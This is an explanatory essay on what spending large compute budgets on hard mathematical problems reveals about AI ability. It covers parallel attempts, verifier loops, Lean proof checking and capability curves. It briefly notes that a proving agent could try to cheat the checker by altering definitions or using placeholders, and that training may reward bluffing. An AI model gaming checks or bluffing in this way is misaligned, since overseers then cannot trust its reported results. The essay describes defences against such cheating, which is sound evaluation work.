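# Does spending more compute on a hard mathematical problem show what AI systems can achieve?

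## How computing power is spent on a mathematical problem

In 2026 AI systems began to solve well-known open problems in mathematics that specialists had worked on for years or decades. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes dozens of solutions within a few months, some by AI alone and some by people who relied heavily on it, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The cost of the computing varied widely. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total for ten new results at roughly $2,000, or about $200 a problem. For the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, OpenAI executives told reporters the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).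 People who follow the field disagree about what such an expensive success shows about the ability of AI systems, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the money is spent on.

### Tokens, reasoning and training

All of these results came from language models, which read and write text in tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one, and OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough average of three quarters of an English word. To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A reasoning model writes a long stretch of working before it gives an answer. It may try a lemma, compute a small case, run into a contradiction and back up. Each token of the working becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, so the model can use earlier steps in later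 ones. Users mostly do not see these reasoning tokens, but OpenAI bills them as output.

Training happens earlier and requires its own compute. During training, a developer uses a vast amount of text and practice problems to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities. Test-time compute is the computing power used afterwards on a particular problem, with the parameters fixed. Whatever the model works out during a run exists only as text, which is lost afterwards unless a program saves it.

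The two uses of compute can partly replace each other. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Gemini Deep Think, a Google DeepMind reasoning model. The January 2026 version needed about a hundredth of the test-time compute of the July 2025 version to reach the same score on a set of olympiad-style proof problems. So a budget (the limit on tokens, money or hours set for an attempt) is only meaningful relative to a particular model.

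Rybin (2026), in *On LLM Math Capabilities*, uses 50 tokens a second as a typical speed, so ten minutes of reasoning produce 30,000 tokens. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model at $50 per million output tokens, which makes the cost $1.50. The same number of tokens would cost $1.20 with Claude Fable 5.2, at the price of $40 per million given by Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

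### Ways to spend a larger budget

The simplest way to spend more compute is to let the model reason for longer, so that later steps can build on earlier ones and the model can drop an approach that has failed. Rybin judges from a curve published by OpenAI that tokens spent on longer reasoning raise the success rate more than the same number spent on separate tries. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) tested five open models on three benchmarks. Successive attempts that built on one another beat a vote among independent attempts in 95.6% of configurations at an equal token budget. In *ParaThinker* (2025), by contrast, accuracy stalled as the reasoning grew longer, and simple voting did as well with the same number of tokens. The paper attributes this to the first few tokens, which can lock a model into a poor approach that it does not later escape. Both papers tested models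 that the systems of 2026 have long overtaken, so neither is strong evidence about the right mix of longer reasoning and separate attempts today.

GPT-6 Astra can produce at most 128,000 tokens in one response, which cost about $6.40. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* warns that a model can reach its limit before it gives an answer, in which case the user still pays for the reasoning. Spending thousands of dollars on a problem therefore requires running the model many times.

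One can do that in parallel. Each copy starts afresh, and because the model picks its tokens partly at random, the copies diverge, so a bad opening in one does not spoil the others. More copies raise the chance that at least one succeeds (researchers write this chance as pass@k, for k attempts). But somebody or something then has to pick out the good one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, express this as a product:

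chance of a correct submission = chance that some candidate is correct × chance of choosing a correct one, given that there is one

A poor method of selecting among candidate answers can waste much of the benefit of generating them. Yang and colleagues saved sets of candidate programs from five low-cost models and applied different selection rules to the same sets. Keeping the program that passed the most public test cases gave 453 correct submissions out of 500. Letting the model judge its own candidates gave 376, partly because the judging stage sometimes returned no usable choice. On competition mathematics problems, which have no public test cases, judging gave 186 correct answers out of 292 and majority voting gave 182.

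The same study shows that extra attempts do not always make up for a weaker model. On 60 competition problems, the low-cost model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 77% with a single attempt per problem and 87% with three attempts and a judging stage, which cost about 18 cents a problem. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, scored 95% with a single attempt per problem, at about 10 cents each. These budgets were at most four times that of a single answer, a tiny fraction of what developers have spent on open problems.

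A system can also alternate between generating and checking, so that selection happens during the run. Feng and colleagues built an agent called Aletheia that uses one underlying model in three roles. A generator writes a solution, a verifier checks it for errors, and a reviser fixes them. The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or the agent runs out of attempts. They built it because reasoning alone had reached a limit. As they increased Deep Think's compute by orders of magnitude, its accuracy on olympiad-style problems rose and then flattened. With the same base model, Aletheia did better than Deep Think at every level of compute they tested, and it reached 95.1% on the olympiad-style set.

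Feng and colleagues offer two guesses about why a model can catch an error on a second look that it missed while writing. Training may reward bluffing, or a long trace of working may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is, and a separate check leaves that trace out. The checking loop also makes Aletheia more likely to return no solution. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it gave solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct.

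Revision can also lower accuracy, and Yang and colleagues give a formula for when it does. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are correct, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *d* the share of correct answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is (1 − *p*)*r* − *pd*. If revision repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of correct ones, it helps only when fewer than two thirds of the first answers are correct. On a famous open problem, *p* is close to zero, so there is almost nothing to spoil and further rounds look attractive, but it becomes difficult to recognize the correct proof when it appears.

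Another option is to suggest different approaches to different copies. Rybin's examples are instructions to solve the problem with algebraic number theory, probability or arithmetic sieves. The copies then try ideas that identical prompts might never produce. A mathematician who picks the approaches also does part of the work, by deciding where the copies search.

The most elaborate arrangement is a group of agents that exchange results. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a code interpreter, and decides its own next step. The software that supplies its tools, memory and budget limits is called the harness. Adamczewski and Bloom describe their harness in full in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of open problems posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent gets a command line, a text editor, mathematical software, an offline library of 476,000 mathematics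 papers, persistent memory, helper agents it can delegate to, and a display of the time and money remaining. It stops at $300 or 72 hours. In an earlier test on other open conjectures, however, neither the paper library nor the more elaborate agent design improved on a basic agent with minimal tools.

When several agents work on a problem together, one agent's partial result can save another agent work. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a case in which eight agents had to prove that a certain system of polynomials lacks unique factorization, the property by which every whole number breaks into primes in only one way. One agent posted a key argument along with a warning about a step that would not go through automatically, another proved a lemma about constant terms, and a third posted a proof outline with three gaps. Another agent read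 these messages before its first check and had a complete proof by its third. A single agent and a group of four both failed on the same task. This is one case picked for illustration, so it does not show how often groups succeed.

When agents share lemmas, a false one can mislead every agent that reads it. *Danus* (2026) describes a system designed to address this problem. Its agents work in parallel on a shared graph of facts, and a fact enters the graph only after a separate check. However, as *Turing Agent* (2026) points out, the checker in Danus is a language model, not a formal proof checker.

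Combining these ways of spending compute multiplies the cost. The table starts from the ten-minute run, priced at $50 per million tokens, and ignores the smaller charge for text the model reads.

| What the budget pays for | Output tokens | Cost | Shortest possible time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One run | 30,000 | $1.50 | 10 minutes |
| Ten copies in parallel | 300,000 | $15 | 10 minutes |
| Ten rounds, each with ten copies | 3 million | $150 | 100 minutes |
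| The same for ten suggested approaches | 30 million | $1,500 | 100 minutes |

Rybin makes a similar calculation for longer runs. He prints a result of $360, but the factors he lists multiply to $3,600. Even $3,600 is small next to the cost of the Navier–Stokes run. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports approximately 130 billion output tokens for that run, equivalent to a million responses of the maximum length that GPT-6 Astra allows.

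Dollar figures measure computing power only loosely. OpenAI charges half price for work that can wait and double for its fast mode. Its figure of $2,000 for ten results uses the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Adamczewski and Bloom put GPT-6 Astra's prices at about twice those. Unreleased models have no list price. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems in that effort would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public rate, but added that nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run. Token counts are a somewhat better measure, at least when the model stays the same.

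### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

A large compute budget produces many wrong proofs, and some of them will look right. If a checker approves one wrong proof in a hundred, it will approve about ten in a thousand, and more compute will add to that number. This is why so much of the recent work ends with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Lean is a formal language in which a person or a model writes out definitions, a theorem and a proof in complete detail. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms by the permitted rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem as written follows from the axioms, regardless of how the proof was produced. Adamczewski and Bloom take extra precautions because an agent could try to cheat. Their checker confirms that the agent has proved exactly the statement they set, with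 none of its definitions altered. It rejects any axiom beyond Lean's standard three, which also rules out "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. It then runs the whole proof through the kernel again in a sealed environment that the agent cannot access. One still has to trust the kernel, the checker and that environment, but this requires far less trust than relying on a referee to check a 100-page manuscript patiently.

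Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) strictly separates this question from the kernel's check, because a translation into Lean can compile, and even have a proof, while changing the meaning of the original. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an Erdős problem that uses the word "density", which has several technical meanings. An earlier AI system disproved the claim on one reading and proved it on another, and a third reading remains open. Even if these Lean proofs are correct, a person has to decide which of them answers Erdős's question. For Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark, Bloom compared each of the 18 automatically translated statements with the original problem. People also have to judge whether a result is new and whether it matters.

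Formal proof also takes compute. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) observes that formalizing in Lean once took years of expert work and now takes mostly compute. It can take so much that a model finds a correct argument but runs out of compute before it finishes writing the argument in Lean, particularly if the argument rests on standard theorems missing from Lean's library. Failure to produce a Lean proof is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it looks. A completed Lean proof is very strong evidence that the theorem is true, but it doesn't show how the system found the proof.

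### Where the three views part

One view is that spending a lot of compute reveals latent capability, meaning ability the trained model already had but did not show under ordinary prompts and limits. Another is that the compute is mainly used for search, in which enough varied attempts and a reliable checker turn up a proof that any single attempt would probably miss. A third is that people and machines share the achievement, because people chose the problem, built the software that runs the model, suggested approaches and decided which promising ideas to pursue.

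If the model already had the ability to solve the problem, a fresh attempt should often succeed again, and success should rise fairly steadily with more compute. If the success came mainly from search, there should be scattered successes among many failures, some of them unannounced, and a weaker model with the same checker and enough attempts should achieve much of what the stronger one did. The case for joint credit depends on what people supplied before and during the run, and on whether the system would have found the proof without it.

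## The case that a large budget reveals ability the model already has

The view that more compute reveals ability a model already has comes mostly from people who test models. A tester gives a model some tasks, stops each run after a set number of tokens and publishes a score. In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown of OpenAI argued that single scores obscure what models can do, because performance increasingly depends on how much compute the tester allows. He wants testers to publish a curve of performance against compute instead. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wants the same and calls this plot a capability curve in *More compute, more capability*.

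Elicitation is testers' term for the prompts, tools and budget they use to try to bring out what a model can do. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look weak. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's post, compares a tight token limit to testing a human expert under severe time pressure.

### The argument and its premises

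The argument has three steps.

1. A model's parameters stay fixed during a run. If a model fails with 1 million tokens and succeeds with 10 million, it was the same trained model both times.
2. A run can fail simply because its budget ran out, whatever the model might have done next.
3. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget a tester tries, a larger budget would probably have turned some failures into successes. The score is then a lower bound on the model's ability.

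By this argument, when a model proves an open problem at a cost of millions of dollars, the proof shows what the model could already do, and its earlier failures on small budgets show little about its limits.

On this view, the model's parameters already contained the ability to do the work that leads to the proof, though not necessarily the proof itself. In the same sense, an expert who needs a month to prove a theorem is already able to prove it on the first day.

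### What AISI measured

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI. All six used the same simple harness on five benchmarks, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. When the text grew too long, the model summarized it and continued from the summary. It could submit up to 999 answers. In one condition it was told after each submission whether the answer was correct, and in the other it was told only that the answer had been received. Each model made five runs per task in each condition. McFadyen and colleagues then calculated, for every budget up to the limit, the share of runs that had already produced a correct answer.

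| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
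| HealthBench (health questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

AISI's post reports a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam and about 25% on the two software benchmarks. The software figure looks incompatible with the table because AISI measures that gain from 1 million tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues measure from the top of the range that testers already use. The estimate of how much ability a normal budget fails to show therefore depends heavily on which budget is considered normal.

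The FrontierMath result is the most relevant to mathematics, but the evidence for it is weak. The test had only twelve problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means between one and two extra problems solved per model. The problems are also public, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that the newer models may have been trained on some of them.

The cybersecurity evidence is broader. On AISI's suite of narrow hacking tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. In a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

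AISI also compared the number of tokens an agent needs for a task with the time a skilled person needs. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, it took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, whichever agent produced it. Tokens rose as a power of human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long takes an agent about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which is good evidence that some failures come from the budget and not from the model.

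Redwood Research, in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separates two reasons why a model might use more compute. The task may be bigger, or the model may be spending more relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Only the second suggests that the model is using extra compute to make up for weaker ability. Nobody has measured how long a person would need to solve an open problem, so the total cost alone doesn't show which of the two is happening.

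Newer models gained more from extra budget than older ones. AISI estimates how long a human would need for the cyber tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised this estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones generally kept improving. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

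The same budget produces different amounts of success depending on what the model gained from training, which is some of the best evidence that a large budget reveals ability the model already has. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found a similar dependence in published benchmark scores. To reach 70% on a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with ten times as much compute needed about 111,000. But Ruiloba Portilla also found that scores level off in every release period, although newer models can usually use more tokens before this happens, so a score that is still rising may soon level off.

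The way the FrontierMath runs ended is a problem for the argument. When models learned whether their answers were correct, 65% of runs succeeded and only 5% used up their 10 million tokens, so a shortage of tokens explains about one failure in seven at this budget. The harness stopped the remaining 30% because the model had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. In most of those runs the model had run out of new answers, even though the prompt invited it to try a substantially different approach.

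The low end of these curves may understate what an agent can do with a small budget. McFadyen and colleagues looked at how far each long run had got instead of running separate tests with small budgets. METR (2026), an organization that measures the abilities of AI agents, points out that the two methods give the same results only if an agent's behavior doesn't depend on the budget it expects. An agent that knows its budget is small may work differently and do better early on.

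Finally, these budgets are far smaller than the ones in question. In AISI's earlier study, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. The Navier–Stokes run's output alone was 13,000 times as many tokens as a FrontierMath run could use. Curves that stop at 10 million tokens can show that ordinary tests underestimate models, but not what happens with budgets about 10,000 times larger.

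### Olympiad problems and harder mathematics

Google DeepMind tested Gemini Deep Think over a wider range of compute, and human experts graded its full proofs. Feng and colleagues ran the model once per problem at each level of compute, without tools. In *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, Luong and Mirrokni (2026) report a best score of about 90% for the January 2026 version on the olympiad-style problems. At very high compute, that version also solved Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which the July 2025 version had not. By then the problem had been public for six months, so the model may have seen a solution.

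The same version did less well on DeepMind's internal set of PhD-level exercises, where its score started at zero and rose unevenly to about 38% as compute increased. With a single run per problem, some of the unevenness is probably chance. Aletheia, which uses the same base model, reached about 46%.

One case closely fits the view that a large budget reveals ability the model already has. Feng and colleagues had a benchmark problem about eigenweights, a family of constants in arithmetic geometry. Mathematicians on the team already knew the answer, but at first no model could find it. As the team raised the compute, the attempts made visible progress, and eventually the July 2025 version of Deep Think solved the problem. One would expect partial progress before success if a model had the ability but needed more compute to use it. But the model also changed along the way, so the extra compute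 can't fully explain the success.

Feng and colleagues built Aletheia because more compute alone was not enough. Experts found that Deep Think's mistakes and invented facts held it back in longer arguments. This counts against a simple version of the view, in which budget is the model's only limit. The team then gave Deep Think the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly. With the same base model and about twice the compute per problem, Deep Think answered 8. The comparison is biased towards Aletheia because the set contains only its successes, but it suggests that the organization of the compute matters as well as the amount. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test of the agent with a newer model on ten unpublished research problems. Most of the experts consulted judged six of its solutions correct.

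A defender of the view can reply that Aletheia is just better at drawing out what the base model could already do, including finding the five extra answers. Whether that is right depends on what counts as the model.

### Model, harness or whole system

"The model could do it" may refer to the trained model with an ordinary prompt, the model inside a particular harness, or an arrangement that includes other models and people. The second round of First Proof, a challenge built on unpublished research problems, evaluated some of these separately. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the organizers graded ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as a separate system, alongside harnesses that call publicly available models.

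*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes one of those harnesses. An author agent writes a proof and a critic looks for gaps, both running on GPT-5.5 Pro. A proof counts as finished only when a critic with no memory of earlier drafts accepts it. This precaution was useful on one problem, where the regular critic accepted drafts seven times and a fresh critic rejected each one. The referees later judged the proof for that problem incomplete.

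Of the nine problems that Schmitt and colleagues compare, GPT-5.5 Pro alone solved four, at about $12 per problem attempted, or roughly $27 per problem solved. ProofCouncil solved six, at about $350 per problem attempted, or roughly $530 per problem solved.

The results don't establish that GPT-5.5 Pro could already solve the six problems by itself. The author agent could also consult Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, and Claude suggested a correct direction on one of the six. The comparison also lacks the obvious control of spending $350 a problem on repeated attempts by GPT-5.5 Pro alone, so one can't tell how much the harness helped and how much the larger budget did. AISI acknowledges that its earlier cyber study also could not precisely separate the contributions of harness and model.

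Results are the strongest evidence of the model's own ability when the harness is plain and the same for every model, as in the study by McFadyen and colleagues. Results from an elaborate harness are evidence of what the model and harness can do together. Safety testers have little reason to care about the difference, since anyone with access to the model can build a harness around it, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to know which abilities the model gained in training.

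### Whether an ability can cost millions to use

A system can eventually solve a problem with fixed parameters and still lack mathematical ability. A short program could list every string of symbols, shortest first, and pass each one to Lean. Given unlimited time, it would find a proof of any theorem that has one, without any change to its code. Nobody would say that it had a latent ability to do mathematics. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰ strings of 100 characters, so in practice the program would never reach a proof of that length.

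The reply is that a language model's run of 130 billion tokens explores only a tiny part of that space, so the model must narrow the search almost entirely through its own judgment about what to write next. This is a good reply, but it implies that "ability" must be defined with some limit on compute, and the argument from fixed parameters doesn't provide one.

METR's review of ways to measure ability includes the score at a fixed budget, the score at which further spending brings little improvement, and the cost of reaching a fixed score. Another measure is the expenditure horizon, the highest spending at which an agent still does at least as well as people with the same money. This is a reasonable way to judge costly proofs. A few million dollars would pay a small group of mathematicians for several years. If such a group would probably not have solved the problem, then the system that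 did has an unusual ability, even at that price. The comparison has to include all the costs, including failed runs and the human work that a successful run built on. Because the horizon is measured in dollars, it also shifts as prices fall.

McFadyen and colleagues also require at least two independent runs to solve a task before they count it as within a model's reach, to rule out lucky successes. A single success on a famous problem doesn't meet that standard until a second independent run also solves it.

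A curve that rises steadily with spending is weaker evidence of ability than it looks, because blind repetition also produces one. Suppose a system makes independent attempts at an optimization task and keeps the best. If one session makes ten attempts and another makes one, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the odds are ten to one that the longer session produced it. The odds are the same for a hundred attempts against ten, and for any other tenfold increase in spending, even though the system learns nothing between attempts.

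Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) used this as a baseline in *When Agents Slow Down*. They tested four AI agents on fourteen programming and optimization tasks, with up to 100 million tokens per session. The agents improved throughout. Early in a session, several of them gained faster than the baseline, which suggests they were building on their own work. By the largest budgets, all four had fallen below it on the pooled tasks, so a fresh start would have been a better use of the tokens. On programming contest tasks with records of human performance, the strongest contestants kept improving for days and overtook the agents.

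None of those tasks required a proof, and the mathematical evidence is more favorable to long runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one FrontierMath run of 10 million tokens with ten runs of 1 million, counting the ten as a success if any one of them was correct. Averaged over all six models, the ten short runs did slightly better, at 65.3% against 62.5%, but for the three newest models the single long run did better. With twelve problems, this is only a hint that a long run provides something more attempts alone would not. The case for latent capability is therefore strongest on the part of the curve where continuing a run works better than starting again, and a rising curve alone does not show where that part ends.

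### Fields where answers are hard to check

On HealthBench, where a grader marks answers to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote, every model stopped improving within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its work and recover from mistakes, as in code, hacking and mathematics. Gains may be weaker where feedback is missing, late or unreliable.

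The detailed results in McFadyen and colleagues support this case. When they split the HealthBench budget into ten short runs, the share of questions with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. Within a single run, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They could produce better answers than they settled on but could not reliably tell which ones were better, so some of their ability went unused even with a larger budget.

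On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools, further submissions added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 points when they did not. On FrontierMath, where models could run code and test their own ideas, the gains were 7.5 and 5.3 points, too close to distinguish with so few problems. Even the results without feedback somewhat overstate the models' ability, because McFadyen and colleagues count a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, and someone still has to identify that answer. Lean can check a formal proof with very little computation, but a doctor with ten plausible diagnoses has no comparable way to check them.

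The HealthBench curve may also be flat because the questions depend on knowledge that more reasoning can't supply, or because the grader, a small language model, doesn't recognize further improvement. Even a good way to check answers doesn't guarantee that gains continue. Agents can run their code on SWE-Bench Pro, but they still gained almost nothing beyond 16 million tokens.

A steep improvement in mathematical results as compute increases is therefore weak evidence about medicine, law or policy. If a million dollars of compute produced a proof, there is good reason to expect larger budgets to help with other problems whose answers a program can check. But when nobody can verify advice until long afterwards, spending the same amount might produce thousands more answers without any way to identify the best one.

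## The case that a large budget mainly pays for search

In mathematics, wrong attempts do little harm because the proof checker Lean can reject them with little computation. If a checker never accepts a wrong proof and a model has any chance of writing a correct one, enough attempts will eventually produce one. On the view that a large budget mainly pays for search, an expensive proof therefore shows that the developer had a reliable checker and kept paying for attempts, but it shows little about the quality of a typical attempt.

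Spending a large budget on a problem is often compared to putting monkeys at typewriters, who would produce Shakespeare given unlimited time. *The Infinite Monkeys Aren't Random Anymore*, a mathematician's essay about one of OpenAI's results, accepts part of the comparison. According to the essay, generating attempts on a large scale works because an automatic grader picks out the good ones, so nobody has to read them all.

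### What repeated attempts can do

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt at a problem succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Rybin estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro solves minor open problems in roughly 0.4% of attempts. If every problem had the same 0.4% chance, 100 attempts would give a 33% chance of at least one success, 173 would give an even chance, 575 would give 90%, and 1,000 would give 98%. Somebody who saw only one attempt would probably conclude that the model can't solve a problem that it would almost certainly solve in 1,000 attempts. But Rybin thinks it more likely that the model can solve about 0.4% of the problems and has little chance with the rest, in which case most of the extra attempts would be wasted.

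The classic evidence for repeated attempts is *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which gave small open models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. Pythia-160M, tiny even by 2024 standards, correctly answered 0.27% of the problems in a standard mathematics benchmark on a single attempt. With 10,000 attempts, it reached the right answer at least once on 57% of them. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since only the final answer counted. Guessing is much less of a concern on programming problems, where the code has to pass tests. On those, Gemma-2B, another small model, solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

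Brown and colleagues also found that a weaker model can be more cost-effective. On a set of real software issues, five attempts by a cheap DeepSeek model solved 29.6%. Single attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost more than three times as much in total, solved 24.0% and 26.7%. Within a family of models, the curves of success against number of attempts had similar shapes and differed mainly by a horizontal shift on a logarithmic scale. Over the range they tested, using a better model in the family therefore had about the same effect as multiplying the number of attempts by a constant, which is strong evidence for the view that a large budget mainly pays for search.

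In the same experiments, none of the eight Pythia models solved any of the programming contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts per problem, perhaps because their training data contained little code. If *p* is close enough to zero, no practical *k* helps. Success also depended on picking out a right answer from the attempts. When Llama-3-8B went from 100 attempts to 10,000 on the mathematics problems, the share with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when a vote or a scoring model had to pick the answer, the largest improvement in the share answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

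### How much selection can add

There is a limit to what a checker can contribute by picking the best of many independent attempts. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

pass@k ≤ *k* × *p*

Making *k* attempts therefore multiplies the chance of success by at most *k*. That is at most log₂(*k*) bits of information, because each bit stands for a factor of two. Similarly, a checker that picks one of *k* candidates supplies only that candidate's number, which is about 20 binary digits long for a million candidates.

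A proof contains much more than 20 bits of information. Specifying a page of 3,000 characters, each one of 100 possible symbols, takes about 20,000 bits, though this overstates the difficulty because many different pages would prove the same theorem and much of any page is grammar and notation. But even if only the mathematical choices count, a proof with 20 steps, each with one right option in 100, takes 133 bits to specify. A million attempts supply at most 20 of those bits, and the other 113 have to come from the trained model, its prompt and any hints from people.

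Choosing among many attempts adds little information, which is a serious problem for the simple version of the search view. If OpenAI had spent the whole Navier–Stokes budget on a million independent attempts, choosing the best one would have added about 20 bits of information, and spending ten times as much would have added a little over three more. *The Infinite Monkeys Aren't Random Anymore* makes the same point without the arithmetic, arguing that training on the mathematical literature has already removed nearly all useless strings.

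### Checking each step

The limit applies only when the attempts are independent and the checker does nothing but pick a winner. OpenAI's run differed because it used as many as 10,000 agents working together, according to Metz's New York Times report, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. When later attempts build on the checker's earlier verdicts, each yes-or-no verdict can add at most one bit of information, so a million verdicts could in principle add a million bits.

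Suppose the model gets each step of the earlier 20-step proof right once in 100 tries. If it has to write the whole proof before anyone checks it, it succeeds with probability (1/100)²⁰ and would need 10⁴⁰ runs on average. If a checker has to approve each step before the model continues, the model needs about 100 samples per step, or 2,000 in all. The table shows the same calculation for better models.

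| Chance of getting a step right | Expected runs, checking only the finished proof | Expected samples, checking every step |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 10⁴⁰ | 2,000 |
| 10% | 10²⁰ | 200 |
| 50% | about 1 million | 40 |
| 90% | about 8 | 22 |

When a proof is checked only at the end, making a model ten times more likely to get each of twenty steps right reduces the expected number of runs by a factor of 10²⁰. No budget can make up for a difference that large, so success at an affordable price is strong evidence that the model is good. When every step is checked, the same improvement reduces the expected work only by a factor of ten. A developer can make up for that by spending more, so an affordable success is much weaker evidence about the model.

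The checker in this example accepts only *useful* steps, while Lean accepts any *valid* step, including those that lead nowhere. Suppose that for every useful step Lean also accepts ten useless ones. A search that can't tell them apart then faces 11²⁰ possible paths, or about 7 × 10²⁰. Something has to select the valid steps that bring the proof closer. If the model does this, that is a large part of the ability in question. If a person lists the lemmas beforehand, that person has narrowed the search.

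So search and ability can partly replace each other, and we can't tell from a single success how much each contributed. One way to find out is to keep the checker and the budget and swap in a weaker model. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this test. The researchers started with 53,682 high-school competition problems and removed those with ambiguous or hard-to-grade answers, along with those that a small reasoning model solved within 16 attempts. From a random sample of the rest, they kept only the problems that o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini, two stronger models, answered correctly within two attempts. They then gave a range of smaller models 1,024 attempts at each remaining problem. There were 181 problems that at least one model failed to solve, and all eleven base models failed on 41 of these.

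On those 41 problems, two attempts by stronger models succeeded where more than 11,000 attempts by smaller, weaker models failed. The selection exaggerates this contrast because it kept only problems that a stronger model could solve. Still, the problems were not especially hard for people, with a median difficulty of about 4 out of 10. The comparison covers only final answers from separate attempts, so it doesn't show how the weaker models would do with a checker at every step.

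### Eleven attempts at one research problem

The 20-step calculation also assumes that steps succeed or fail independently. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with invented algebraic systems that could not have been in the training data. Models were trained on single operations and then given chains of two to five. Their success rate on a chain correlated with the product of their success rates on its steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. So the assumption is reasonable for chains of routine calculations.

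It looks doubtful that using more compute on research problems shows what AI systems can achieve. In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki analyzed eleven independent runs on a problem he had contributed to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Each run used an unnamed leading model that could execute code, and generated more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning. One of the eleven runs reached the correct answer. The official solution has seven steps, and the table shows how far the ten failed runs got.

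| Step in the official solution | Failed runs with the whole step | Failed runs with part of it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reduce the problem to a simpler structure | 4 | 6 |
| Compute a key number attached to the objects | 6 | 4 |
| Recognize that the objects belong to a special class | 0 | 7 |
| Construct related objects from them | 1 | 5 |
| Turn these into a counting formula | 0 | 5 |
| Work out which cases meet the conditions | 2 | 4 |
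| Use symmetry to simplify the final calculation | 0 | 1 |

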